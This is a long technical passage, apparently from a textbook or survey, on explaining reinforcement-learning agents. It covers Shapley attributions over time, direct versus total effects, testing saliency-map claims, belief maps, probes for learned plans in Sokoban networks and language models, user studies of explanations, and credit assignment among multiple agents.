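Kim and Park's ablation partly supports this. They measured how much deletion raises the error on the transformer data. The complete method scored 25.86, and replacing its detected segments with fixed windows lowered the score to 23.25. Keeping the detected segments but removing the grouping of variables lowered it to 18.15, while fixed windows without grouping scored 20.79. The grouping therefore contributed more than the detected segments, which did worse than fixed windows when variables were not grouped.

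An engineer could start with equal segments, then recalculate with twice as many and check whether the same part of the run still gets the credit. For an agent, boundaries based on the task are often better, such as those between reading the arrow, walking and turning. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) similarly treats each coherent stretch of a business process log as one player, because a score for a single event often doesn't account for the events around it.

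If a method computes scores for segments but a plot shows a score for every step, each segment's score has to be divided by the number of steps in it. Otherwise a 20-step segment with a score of 0.1 appears to contribute 2 in total. Papadeas and colleagues found that this correction improved their evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases.

A time step's score can depend on whether the players are features or steps. Suppose the agent sees two features at step 1 and one at step 5, and the output is the product of all three. Each feature is 1, with a baseline of 0. If the features are the players, each scores 1/3, so the two features of step 1 add up to 2/3, but if the steps are the players, each step scores 1/2.

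*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) addresses this mismatch in networks that predict interactions, such as Wikipedia edits, from past events. It uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in groups, in which the members of a group always join one after another. In the example, the two features of step 1 then score 1/4 each and the feature of step 5 scores 1/2, so the features of each step add up to that step's score. By breaking down events' scores this way, Sussek and Heindorf discovered that a widely used implementation of one such network read the events' timestamps incorrectly.

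The choice of which coalitions to compare can change the attributions even when the players look alike. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (2022) tested two versions of SHAP for time series. One compared each value with all other values at all times, while the other compared one variable's course over time with those of the other variables. The results were strikingly different, and the two versions generally differed on which prediction had the larger scores.

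*OrdShap* also points out that these methods keep the order of the steps fixed, so they mix the effect of what the agent saw with the effect of when it saw it. *OrdShap* separates the two by moving observations to other positions. The reordered sequences are harder to interpret for an agent in a physical environment, which can't see a junction before it has walked down the corridor that leads to it.

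### Direct and total effect

In the first example, the walk to the junction was the same whichever way the arrow pointed. Usually, an early observation also changes what the agent sees later. Suppose a robot follows a sign into the left or right corridor, or picks one at random if there is no sign. The right corridor has a red marker and the left has a blue one. At the end, the robot chooses its turn based only on the marker it saw, east for red and west for blue. In the recorded run, the sign pointed right, and the robot saw red and turned east.

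An engineer can measure the sign's effect on the last move in two ways.

- The *direct effect* keeps later observations as recorded. The engineer removes the sign from the history but leaves the red marker in it. The robot still turns east with probability 1, so the direct effect is 0.
- The *total effect* lets later events change. The engineer runs the robot again from the start without the sign. Half the time it enters the left corridor, sees blue and turns west. The probability of turning east falls from 1 to 0.5, so the total effect is 0.5.

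The difference between the two is the *indirect effect*, which is also 0.5 here. Both calculations let the network recompute its memory, so the arrow has a direct effect of 0.5 in the ten-step corridor. In that example the agent carries the information, whereas here the corridor carries it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) uses the same distinction to divide Shapley values into a direct and an indirect part. When a feature joins a coalition, the direct part is the change in the output with the distribution of the missing features held fixed. The indirect part is the further change that occurs because the new feature alters that distribution. Marginal removal keeps the distribution fixed, so marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects. The table shows what this means for the robot's last move.

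| Calculation | Score of the sign | Score of the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, marginal removal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional removal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values, all orders | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values, earlier steps always join first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rerun without the sign, or without the marker | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conditional removal splits the credit because the sign and the marker always occur together, and the result is neither the direct effect nor the total effect. Causal Shapley values give the same numbers, but the split is better justified because they treat the marker as a consequence of the sign. The sign still gets only part of the credit because their average includes orders in which the marker is added first, and adding the sign then changes nothing. If the sign and the marker instead shared a common cause and did not influence each other,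 conditional removal would still give the sign 0.25, while causal Shapley values would give it 0.

If only the orders that follow time are allowed, the sign gets the full 0.5. Heskes and colleagues note that people may judge chains of events this way, since some theories suggest that they blame the root cause most. But the rule can also move credit between steps that have no causal link. Suppose an agent sees independent binary digits at steps 1 and 5 and opens a door only if they differ. With all orders allowed, each digit scores 0.25. With time order, the first scores 0 and the second 0.5, because the first digit alone does not help predict whether the door will open.

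Sometimes the direct and the indirect effect have opposite signs. Imagine a vehicle that hears an ice warning and chooses a salted street over an icy one. At the next junction it brakes hard with these probabilities:

| | Icy street | Salted street |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the warning | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Did not hear it | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With the warning, the vehicle takes the salted street and brakes hard with probability 0.6. Without it, the vehicle would have taken the icy street and also braked hard with probability 0.6, so the total effect is 0. With the street held fixed as the salted one, the direct effect of the warning is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Both numbers help explain why the vehicle braked on a salted road, because the total effect alone would suggest that the warning made no difference.

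### Why adding up per-step scores does not explain a run

Adding the scores for each decision can misrepresent how features contributed to a whole run. For the robot's choice of corridor, the sign scores 0.5. For its last move, marginal removal gives the sign 0 and the marker 0.5. The sign and the marker therefore total 0.5 each, as if they had contributed equally and independently.

But the recorded course, right and then east, has probability 1 with the sign and 0.5 without it. The difference to attribute is therefore 0.5, while the scores add up to 1. With ten more junctions, each with a marker that depends on the previous turn, the scores would add up to 6, and the probability of the recorded course without the sign would still be 0.5. The sum counts each marker as a new contribution, although the sign determined them all.

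Scores for predicted returns fail differently because their baseline is the average over the states visited. The road-sign vehicle's scores at the 10-mile and 2-mile junctions therefore cancel, summing to 0 over the trip even though the vehicle collected 8 points.

Because Shapley values are linear, scores from separate calculations can be added if every calculation uses the same players and the sum of the outputs is meaningful. Both conditions hold when the outputs are the logarithms of the action probabilities and the players are all the observations of the run. The sum then explains the logarithm of the probability that the agent would choose all the recorded actions, given the recorded observations. But it omits every effect that passes through the environment, because the observations stay as recorded.

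SVERL's outcome game includes such effects, but it hides features in only one state. In the ten-step corridor, the arrow's outcome score at step 1 would be 0 because the agent walks on whether or not the arrow is hidden there. Yet without the arrow, the agent would take the wrong turn half the time.

### What a rerun requires

Measuring a total effect takes more than access to the policy. The engineer needs:

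1. A simulator that can return the environment, and the agent's memory, to the moment just before the observation in question.
2. A rule for what the agent sees instead. If the sign is hidden, the last move changes half the time, and the effect is 0.5. If the sign points the other way, the last move always changes, and the effect is 1.
3. Control over the random numbers that drive the environment and the agent's choices.
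4. An outcome that both runs share. If the left corridor is longer, step 12 may be the last move in one run and a step in the middle of the corridor in the other. Reaching the destination, or the return, is easier to compare than the action at a numbered step.

Using the same random numbers in both runs ensures that other events, such as a gust of wind at step 4, occur in both and are not mistaken for an effect of the sign. It is safer to give each source of randomness its own number at every step than to share a single sequence, because one extra draw in the altered run would shift all the later ones. Without matched random numbers, the engineer has to average over many runs.

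Fixing the random numbers does not always determine what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose the simulator draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the robot goes right if u is less than its probability of going right. In the recorded run, u was 0.3. With the sign, the probability was 1 and the robot went right. Without the sign, the probability is 0.5 and the robot still goes right, so the sign seems to have made no difference.

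Another simulator might send the robot *left* if u is less than its probability of going left. With the sign, this probability is 0, so the robot goes right. Without the sign, it is 0.5, and the robot goes left. Both simulators describe the same robot and agree with the recorded run, but they give opposite answers about what it would have done without the sign. An engineer should therefore rerun the simulation with many values of u and report the average of 0.5, which is the same for both simulators.

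If other agents were present, the simulator also has to reproduce how they would respond. Runs of language-model agents raise further practical problems because their tools may have changed the outside world.

Sometimes only recorded data are available. *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome* applied TimeSHAP to the records of patients with brain injuries and warns that the scores show only associations. Drugs that prevent blood clots consistently contributed positively to the predicted outcome. The study's explanation is that doctors probably gave them to patients with a lower risk of bleeding in the brain. A model trained on these records can use the prescription as a sign of low risk, so its scores may describe the model well without showing what would happen if a doctor withheld the drug.

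### How to recognise an explanation that has confused the two effects

Readers can usually spot this confusion by checking the method. If the researchers only passed altered histories to the policy network, no score in the plot is a total effect, even if they write in the caption that the run would have gone differently without the sign. Claims about what would have happened need support from a rerun or a causal model of the environment.

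An early step with a score of 0 may still have influenced the decision. For the robot's last move, marginal removal gives the sign a score of 0, which supports only the claim that the robot no longer used the sign when it made this move. If a later observation with a high score depended on the early one, as the red marker depended on the sign, the early one probably had an indirect effect that the score misses.

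The opposite mistake is to assume that a total effect shows what the network uses. In the rerun, the sign has a total effect of 0.5, but an engineer may find no trace of the sign in the robot's memory at the last move. The right way to test whether the network uses the sign itself is to change the sign and leave the marker alone, even though this produces a history that could not have occurred, with a sign pointing left and a marker from the right corridor.

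An intermediate score such as 0.25 suggests conditional removal or an average over orders. The engineer can compute the two effects separately by altering the sign in the recorded history and rerunning without it. If the first effect is 0 and the second is 0.5, the explanation can state that the sign determined the corridor and the marker determined the last turn.

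## Testing claims about an agent's plan or intention

Tracing a turn back to the sign that caused it explains how the turn came about, but not its purpose. An intention is the future outcome that a choice is directed at, while attribution scores apply to inputs the agent has already received. Observers often infer intentions from these scores. If a heat map of the road-sign vehicle's camera image highlights the arrow, they may conclude that the vehicle is driving to a station on the right, although a vehicle that only obeys arrows could produce the same map.

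### How a bright region becomes an aim

The best-known example comes from the Atari game Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A player who clears a narrow tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it, where it destroys the upper bricks. If a saliency map of a trained agent highlights the area around a half-finished tunnel, that does not by itself show that the agent is aiming at the tunnel.

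The heat map shows that altering those pixels changes the network's output, but not that the network represents them as a tunnel. It could be responding to the dark patch or to that position on the screen. Even a network that recognises tunnels might use them to predict its score rather than to steer the ball.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers tested such inferences. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright region as the thing the agent focused on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. For one, the researchers collected more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, they changed the content of the image, for example by adding an object, and watched how the agent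 responded.

These figures describe the field in 2019, but the type of claim that worried Atrey and colleagues most is still easy to make. One paper said that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

### Turning a heat map into a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a procedure for testing such claims:

1. Write the claim in a fixed form: a set of objects X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in a behaviour B. For Breakout, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it.
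2. Find a change to the game that leaves the relevant concept intact. A tunnel is still a tunnel if the whole wall moves sideways.
3. Predict the result. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should move with the tunnel.
4. Make the change in the game's internal state, let the game draw the new picture, and compute the saliency again.

The last step avoids the impossible inputs that saliency methods create when they blur or mask pixels. It requires a game whose state researchers can edit, such as ToyBox, the set of rewritten Atari games that Atrey and colleagues used. The edit must also be narrow. Teleporting the player, for example, can alter the concept under test, and then a change in saliency has no clear meaning.

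The same form works for the vehicle. The claim would be that the arrow is salient, so the vehicle has learned to use it to plan a route, and so reaches the station. To test the claim, an engineer can tell the vehicle that the right-hand road is closed and leave the sign unchanged. A vehicle that plans its route should then turn left, while one that obeys arrows will turn right, even if their heat maps at the original junction are identical.

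### What the tests found in Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original saliency pattern. Mirroring the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle, did not preserve it either. The tunnel's high saliency in the original picture therefore depended at least partly on its position.

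The mirroring test refutes the claim that the heat map shows a general ability to recognise tunnels. The agent may still aim at them, because the test measured saliency and not where the ball went. For example, it may have learned to use tunnels only on the side where it usually opens them. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after mirroring would test the behaviour directly.

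The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its position in a familiar sequence of moves. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
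- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 points at every step.

The results are averages over 50 samples and the first 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to that in the original game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant for only one of the changes.

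The agent played worse when the displayed score was wrong, so it evidently depended on the score, as the heat map had suggested. But the heat map could not show how the agent used the score or how much a wrong score would hurt its play. An engineer who had looked only at the heat map would have expected all the modified games to go like the original.

The last hypothesis was that the agent identified nearby enemies in order to avoid them, because enemies seemed to light up as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had a statistically significant correlation for only two of the five enemies. One became more salient as it came closer (a correlation of −0.275) and the other less salient (0.119). Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer and farther away. The effect on saliency was close to 0 for all five, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.97. The impression from watching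 the game was mostly wrong, and the experiment did not confirm that distance caused either correlation.

These results all come from one type of agent with default settings, and Atrey and colleagues stress that they are testing an explanation method, not characterising the agents. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. They also warn that repeatedly changing the scene would not work well with agents that have memory, because such an agent can remember the earlier versions.

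### Why a value cannot reveal the expected path

An agent's values concern the future, but they are not enough to test a claim about its plan. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) shows why with a small decision chain. The agent chooses to go up or down at one node, then chooses again at the next. It earns a reward of 2 if both moves are in the same direction and 1 if they differ, with no discounting.

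| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |
| Down | Up | 1 |

A well-trained agent gives both first moves a value of 2, because it will choose the better second move in either case. Someone who knows only that the starting node is worth 2 cannot tell whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can reliably recover an agent's expected future from its values when several policies are optimal.

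The problem is easy to see with ties, but it also occurs without them. A value is an average over possible futures, so a value of 2 may mean a guaranteed reward of 2 or an equal chance of 4 or 0. Subtracting the values of two actions does not help, since the difference is also a single number.

The proof by Yau and colleagues shows only that the path can't be recovered from the starting value alone, which is narrower than their statement that general methods for such after-the-fact explanations are impossible. An engineer usually has more than one value. If the agent in the chain has gone up, the engineer can look up its values at the second node, which are 2 for up and 1 for down, and see that it will go up again. The recorded first move settles the tie, and the value table and the rules of the environment determine everything after it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out finding the path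 by running the policy forward in a simulator.

### A belief map learned during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Next to each action value q(s, a), the agent stores a *belief map* H(s, a), which lists how often it expects to visit every state and take every action later on, with later visits discounted. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, updates a value after every step by

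q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ q(s′, a*) − q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest value there, and α is the learning rate. The belief map follows the same rule with one substitution:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ].

A marker replaces the reward. It is 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry of the finished map by the reward for that entry's state and action, then adding up the products, gives q(s, a).

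The road-sign vehicle turns right at the 10-mile junction, then left at the 2-mile junction, and arrives. The belief map for the right turn has a 1 for each of these two moves. Their rewards are −1 and −1 + 10 = 9, so the value of the turn is their sum, 8. The map for turning left at the 10-mile junction would list the moves on the left-hand route. Their rewards would also sum to 8, but the two maps would differ.

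The match between map and value holds throughout training if both start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update raises the value of the rewarded move at the end of the decision chain from 0 to 1, and the move's entry in its own map from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying that entry by the reward of 2 gives 1, the move's value. Each later update applies the same weighted average to the map and the value, which is how Yau and colleagues prove the match by induction.

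Subtracting the maps of two actions shows which future events the agent expects from one and not the other. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, this revealed two equally good routes and an action that would have left the taxi stuck in the same state.

The main disadvantage of belief maps is their size. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but they start from random weights, so the maps are no longer guaranteed to match the values. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states, but they did not build this. They judged the maps by inspecting them and did not test whether the maps helped other people.

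### What a forward run still misses

Given the size of the maps, an engineer with a simulator may prefer to run the trained policy forward and watch where it goes. This sometimes gives the wrong reason for the agent's action, because the agent's values come from its training experience, which may differ from what happens in the simulator.

Yau and colleagues show this with blackjack, where a player draws cards to get close to 21 without exceeding it. They trained one agent well and another poorly, on a small, fixed set of recorded games. With a hand of 7 and the dealer showing 5, the poorly trained agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, so the agent stopped drawing too early. A simulator deals cards at their true frequencies, so it would show the cautious play but not the overestimated risk behind it.

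In another task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The physics is deterministic, so forward runs from the same starting point follow the same path. But the agent sees its position and speed only in coarse ranges, 162 combinations in all, so it cannot tell apart many starting points that lead to different paths. Its belief map is therefore spread over many possible futures.

The two methods measure different things, and a difference between their results can help with debugging. For example, if a vehicle avoids a bridge but a forward run across it goes well, the belief map might show that the vehicle expects a traffic jam there, perhaps because its training data came from rush hour.

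Neither method distinguishes an aim from a side effect. If there is a bakery on the vehicle's route, both the forward run and the belief map include it, even though reaching it is not the vehicle's aim. The blackjack agent's map includes going bust, which the agent isn't aiming for either. Multiplying the map by the rewards helps a little, because the bakery then contributes only the usual penalty for a move. But this still doesn't identify intermediate aims, such as reaching a petrol station that has no reward of its own but makes the rest of the trip possible.

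An engineer can test whether an agent is aiming for an outcome by blocking the usual route to it and checking whether the agent finds another. Suppose a vehicle passes a bakery on its way to a petrol station. If the road past the bakery closes and the vehicle reaches the petrol station by another route, passing the bakery was a side effect. If the usual road to the petrol station closes and the vehicle takes a detour to get there, it was probably aiming for the petrol station. Outcome scores for the return do not replace this test, because they measure a feature's value to the agent, not which future the agent pursues.

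### Finding plans inside the network

The agent chooses its actions from the values alone, so the belief map plays no part in its decisions. Some networks, however, contain a representation of their own future actions that influences what they do. To look for one, researchers train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the agent's future actions from the network's internal activity. They then change that activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses the same two steps.

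Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can get stuck, so an early mistake can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Its network has a grid of memory cells that matches the squares of the board.

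For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The labels came from recordings of how the level continued. Since a probe might be able to predict these moves from the board alone, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on only the board. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better, even though the smallest had only 160 parameters and used the activity at a single square.

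To test whether the network used this information, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random patterns of similar size.

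| Layer of the network | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box route, probe patterns | Box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns worked better than the random patterns in every layer, but the exact gaps are uncertain because the results for random patterns had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five sets.

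Other results suggest that the network builds these routes by some kind of search. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found another. In levels without the agent, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them later. In a set of levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent solved none when it had to move immediately. Writing the right plan into its memory let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

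Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network on harder levels. Their probe for box directions could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They measured how well each probe predicted the future with an F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. They also measured how often changing the network's activity changed the agent's action as intended.

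| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well but had almost no influence on the agent, so good prediction is weak evidence that the network uses the information. The 49.3% success rate for box direction understates the result. Some failures involved directions that would have pushed a box into a position it could not leave, and the network tended not to follow these. The rate rose to 82.5% when an intervention counted as successful if any of the other directions worked without trapping the box.

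The figure of 7.1% for the agent's own direction and the success of over 90% in the study by Bush and colleagues come from different interventions. Bush and colleagues changed several squares along two prepared routes and kept doing so as the level went on. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, on levels that were not designed for the test, and the rest of the memory still held the old plan. An engineer who reports that a network "has a plan" should therefore also say how many parts of the plan the intervention changed.

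The two groups also disagree about whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues infer that it evaluates routes from the way it abandons blocked ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found neither several complete plans at once nor a value attached to each, and they conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values spread back along a route from obstacles and erase its last few steps. This could explain how the network drops a bad route without comparing it with others.

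### Why a probe alone is not enough

In language models too, a probe can read information that the model does not use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models went back to the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme, instead of using the information at the line break.

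Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model has nothing to plan. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead but needs no plan. They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". In Qwen-3 models, switching off the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. When writing couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

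This second requirement resembles the test of blocking an outcome, since in both cases the evidence for an aim is that the agent adapts its earlier steps to it. Probes are limited in practice because engineers need access to the network's activity and must guess which concepts to look for. If they label only box directions, they will miss a plan that the network stores in some other form.

### What helps people understand an agent

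Even if an explanation is correct, people may not understand it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether heat maps help people work out an agent's strategy in Pac-Man. They trained three agents with different rewards, so they knew in advance what each had learned to pursue. One played for the normal score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the last had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

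The 133 participants watched short videos of the agents. Some saw randomly chosen moments, while others saw moments selected by an algorithm that picks decisions in which the best action has a much higher value than the second best and avoids repeating similar scenes. Half of each group also saw a heat map over the video. Participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better of two agents.

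| Moments shown | Heat map | Average score for naming objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people selected moments rather than random ones significantly helped them name objects, with or without heat maps, and choose between agents when there were no heat maps. Heat maps made no significant difference. They came closest to significance when people chose between agents after seeing random moments (p = 0.062), and when people who had seen selected moments described a strategy in their own words (p = 0.088). With random moments, the average score for naming objects was lower with heat maps than without, though the statistical test could detect only an improvement.

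The heat maps helped people notice that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. But on average, participants who saw heat maps mentioned them in fewer than one in three of their justifications for answers about an agent's strategy. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen. They took this as a sign that it considered more information, but it had not yet learned what was important.

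Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, ran a larger study with 270 participants and a different kind of local explanation. An agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced it to take bad actions. The local explanation was two numbers, an action's expected task reward and its expected risk. The global explanation was a graph that grouped similar states and showed which actions led from one group to another. The combined explanation, called xSRL, added the two numbers to the graph. Participants had to say what the agent would do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

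| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with task and risk values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the values to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agent and added 3.7 percentage points for the protected one. Shefin and colleagues take their results as confirmation that the combination works best, but with 90 people per explanation and three questions each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The paper reports a larger advantage for one of the three safety mechanisms, with 78.9% for the combination and 40.2% for the graph alone. But 40.2% is inconsistent with the paper's average of 73.7% for the graph, which would require about 67.8%.

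When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, they did about as well with the graph alone as with the graph and values together. Averaged over the three safety mechanisms, 84% chose correctly with the graph, 81% with both and 70% with only the values. In both studies, most of the improvement came from showing people what the agent does in different situations. Someone explaining an agent's strategy to a passenger should therefore start with a few revealing situations, such as a closed road or a missing sign, and add scores for a single decision only if the passenger asks about it.

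## Explaining decisions that depend on other agents

When several agents adapt to one another, a feature can matter to an agent's decision and still get an attribution score of 0. This can happen in a two-player game where Row and Column each choose H or T at the same time. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays H | a, 0 | 0, 1 |
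| Row plays T | 0, c | 1, 0 |

Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. If both stakes, a and c, are positive, then whatever fixed choices they make, one player would gain by switching. The game has one *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own), and both players randomise in it. Let Row play H with probability p and Column play H with probability q.

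- Column earns c(1 − p) from H and p from T. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so p = c/(1 + c).
- Row earns aq from H and 1 − q from T, so q = 1/(1 + a).

Raising both stakes from 1 to 3 therefore raises p from 0.5 to 0.75. An engineer can explain the increase by treating the two stakes as features, with a = c = 1 as the baseline. Raising c alone gives p = 0.75, and raising a alone leaves p at 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.25 for the opponent's stake c and 0 for Row's own stake a. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients give the same scores.

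The scores are correct, because p does not depend on a as long as a is positive. But Row still takes its own payoff into account. If a rose to 3 while Column kept playing H half the time, Row would earn 1.5 from H and 0.5 from T, so it would always play H. In equilibrium, Column responds to the higher a by playing H only a quarter of the time, and Row then earns 0.75 from either choice. With c still at 1, Row's own stake pushes p up from 0.5 to 1 and Column's response brings it back to 0.5, so the two effects add up to the score of 0.

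Scores for the other quantities in the game show where Row's stake has its effect.

| Quantity explained | Stakes of 1 | Stakes of 3 | Score of a | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Row plays H | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability that Column plays H | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Row's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Column's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

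The zero score for Row's own stake also depends on the baseline. If Row lost a point at (H, H), so that a = −1, T would be better for Row whatever Column did, and p would be 0. With a = −1 and c = 1 as the baseline, Row's own stake scores 0.625 and Column's scores 0.125.

A trained network might output c/(1 + c) without reading a. Row's payoff would still help explain the policy, because training with a = −1 would have taught the network to play T. To separate the two effects, an engineer can vary a once with Column's policy fixed and once with Column free to adapt, and report both results.

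### Making the agents the players

An engineer can also score the agents themselves. Let Y(S) be the team's outcome when the agents in the set S follow their trained policies and the others follow a baseline policy. The usual Shapley formula, with Y as the characteristic function, divides the outcome among the agents.

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, builds an explanation method around this idea. It works in four steps:

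1. Learn a model from recorded runs that predicts how actions affect later states and the outcome.
2. Replace one agent's actions with actions from the baseline policy, and use the model to simulate how the environment and the other agents respond.
3. Subtract the average simulated outcome from the recorded one. The difference is the agent's individual effect.
4. If agents interact strongly, repeat the simulation for randomly chosen sets of agents and compute Shapley values.

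The scores depend on the baseline policy, just as feature scores depend on the value that replaces a missing feature. Suppose two cars, A and B, meet at a narrow bridge. The outcome is 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait and −1 if both go. Under the trained policies, A goes and B waits.

| What a removed car does | Both trained | Only A | Only B | Neither | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
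| Waits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes or waits at random | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Follows an older policy that always goes | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

If removed cars wait, A gets all the credit, because no car crosses unless A goes. If removed cars always go, B gets all the credit, because B prevents a crash by waiting. All the scores are correct, but the first row shows which car kept the traffic moving, while the last shows which car prevented an accident.

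The scores also depend on whether the remaining agents are allowed to respond. Suppose B watches A and goes whenever A waits. If removed cars wait, B goes when A is removed, so B alone now also achieves an outcome of 1 and each car scores 0.5. An explanation should therefore specify the baseline policy and whether the other agents could react to it.

Weinberg suggests random actions, no action or an older policy as baselines, but tests only random actions. The tests cover 90 episodes in four small environments, each with two or three agents that followed simple greedy rules. Seven of the ten agents had negative scores, which means that random actions would have led to a better outcome. In a navigation task, the three agents scored −6.6, −9.4 and −10.5, but the paper's text describes them as improving the outcome by 6.60 to 10.46 over the baseline. Because the scores and the text contradict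 each other, these experiments are weak evidence that the method ranks agents correctly.

MACIE also scores how well two agents work together by taking the loss from removing both and subtracting the loss from removing each one alone. Weinberg reads a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy, but the signs are reversed in two simple cases. If a crate takes two robots to lift, removing either robot causes a loss of 1 and so does removing both, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either robot could lift the crate alone, removing one causes no loss and removing both causes a loss of 1, so the score is +1. With two or three agents, a table of the outcome for every set of agents is short enough to print, and it shows readers which agents depend on each other.

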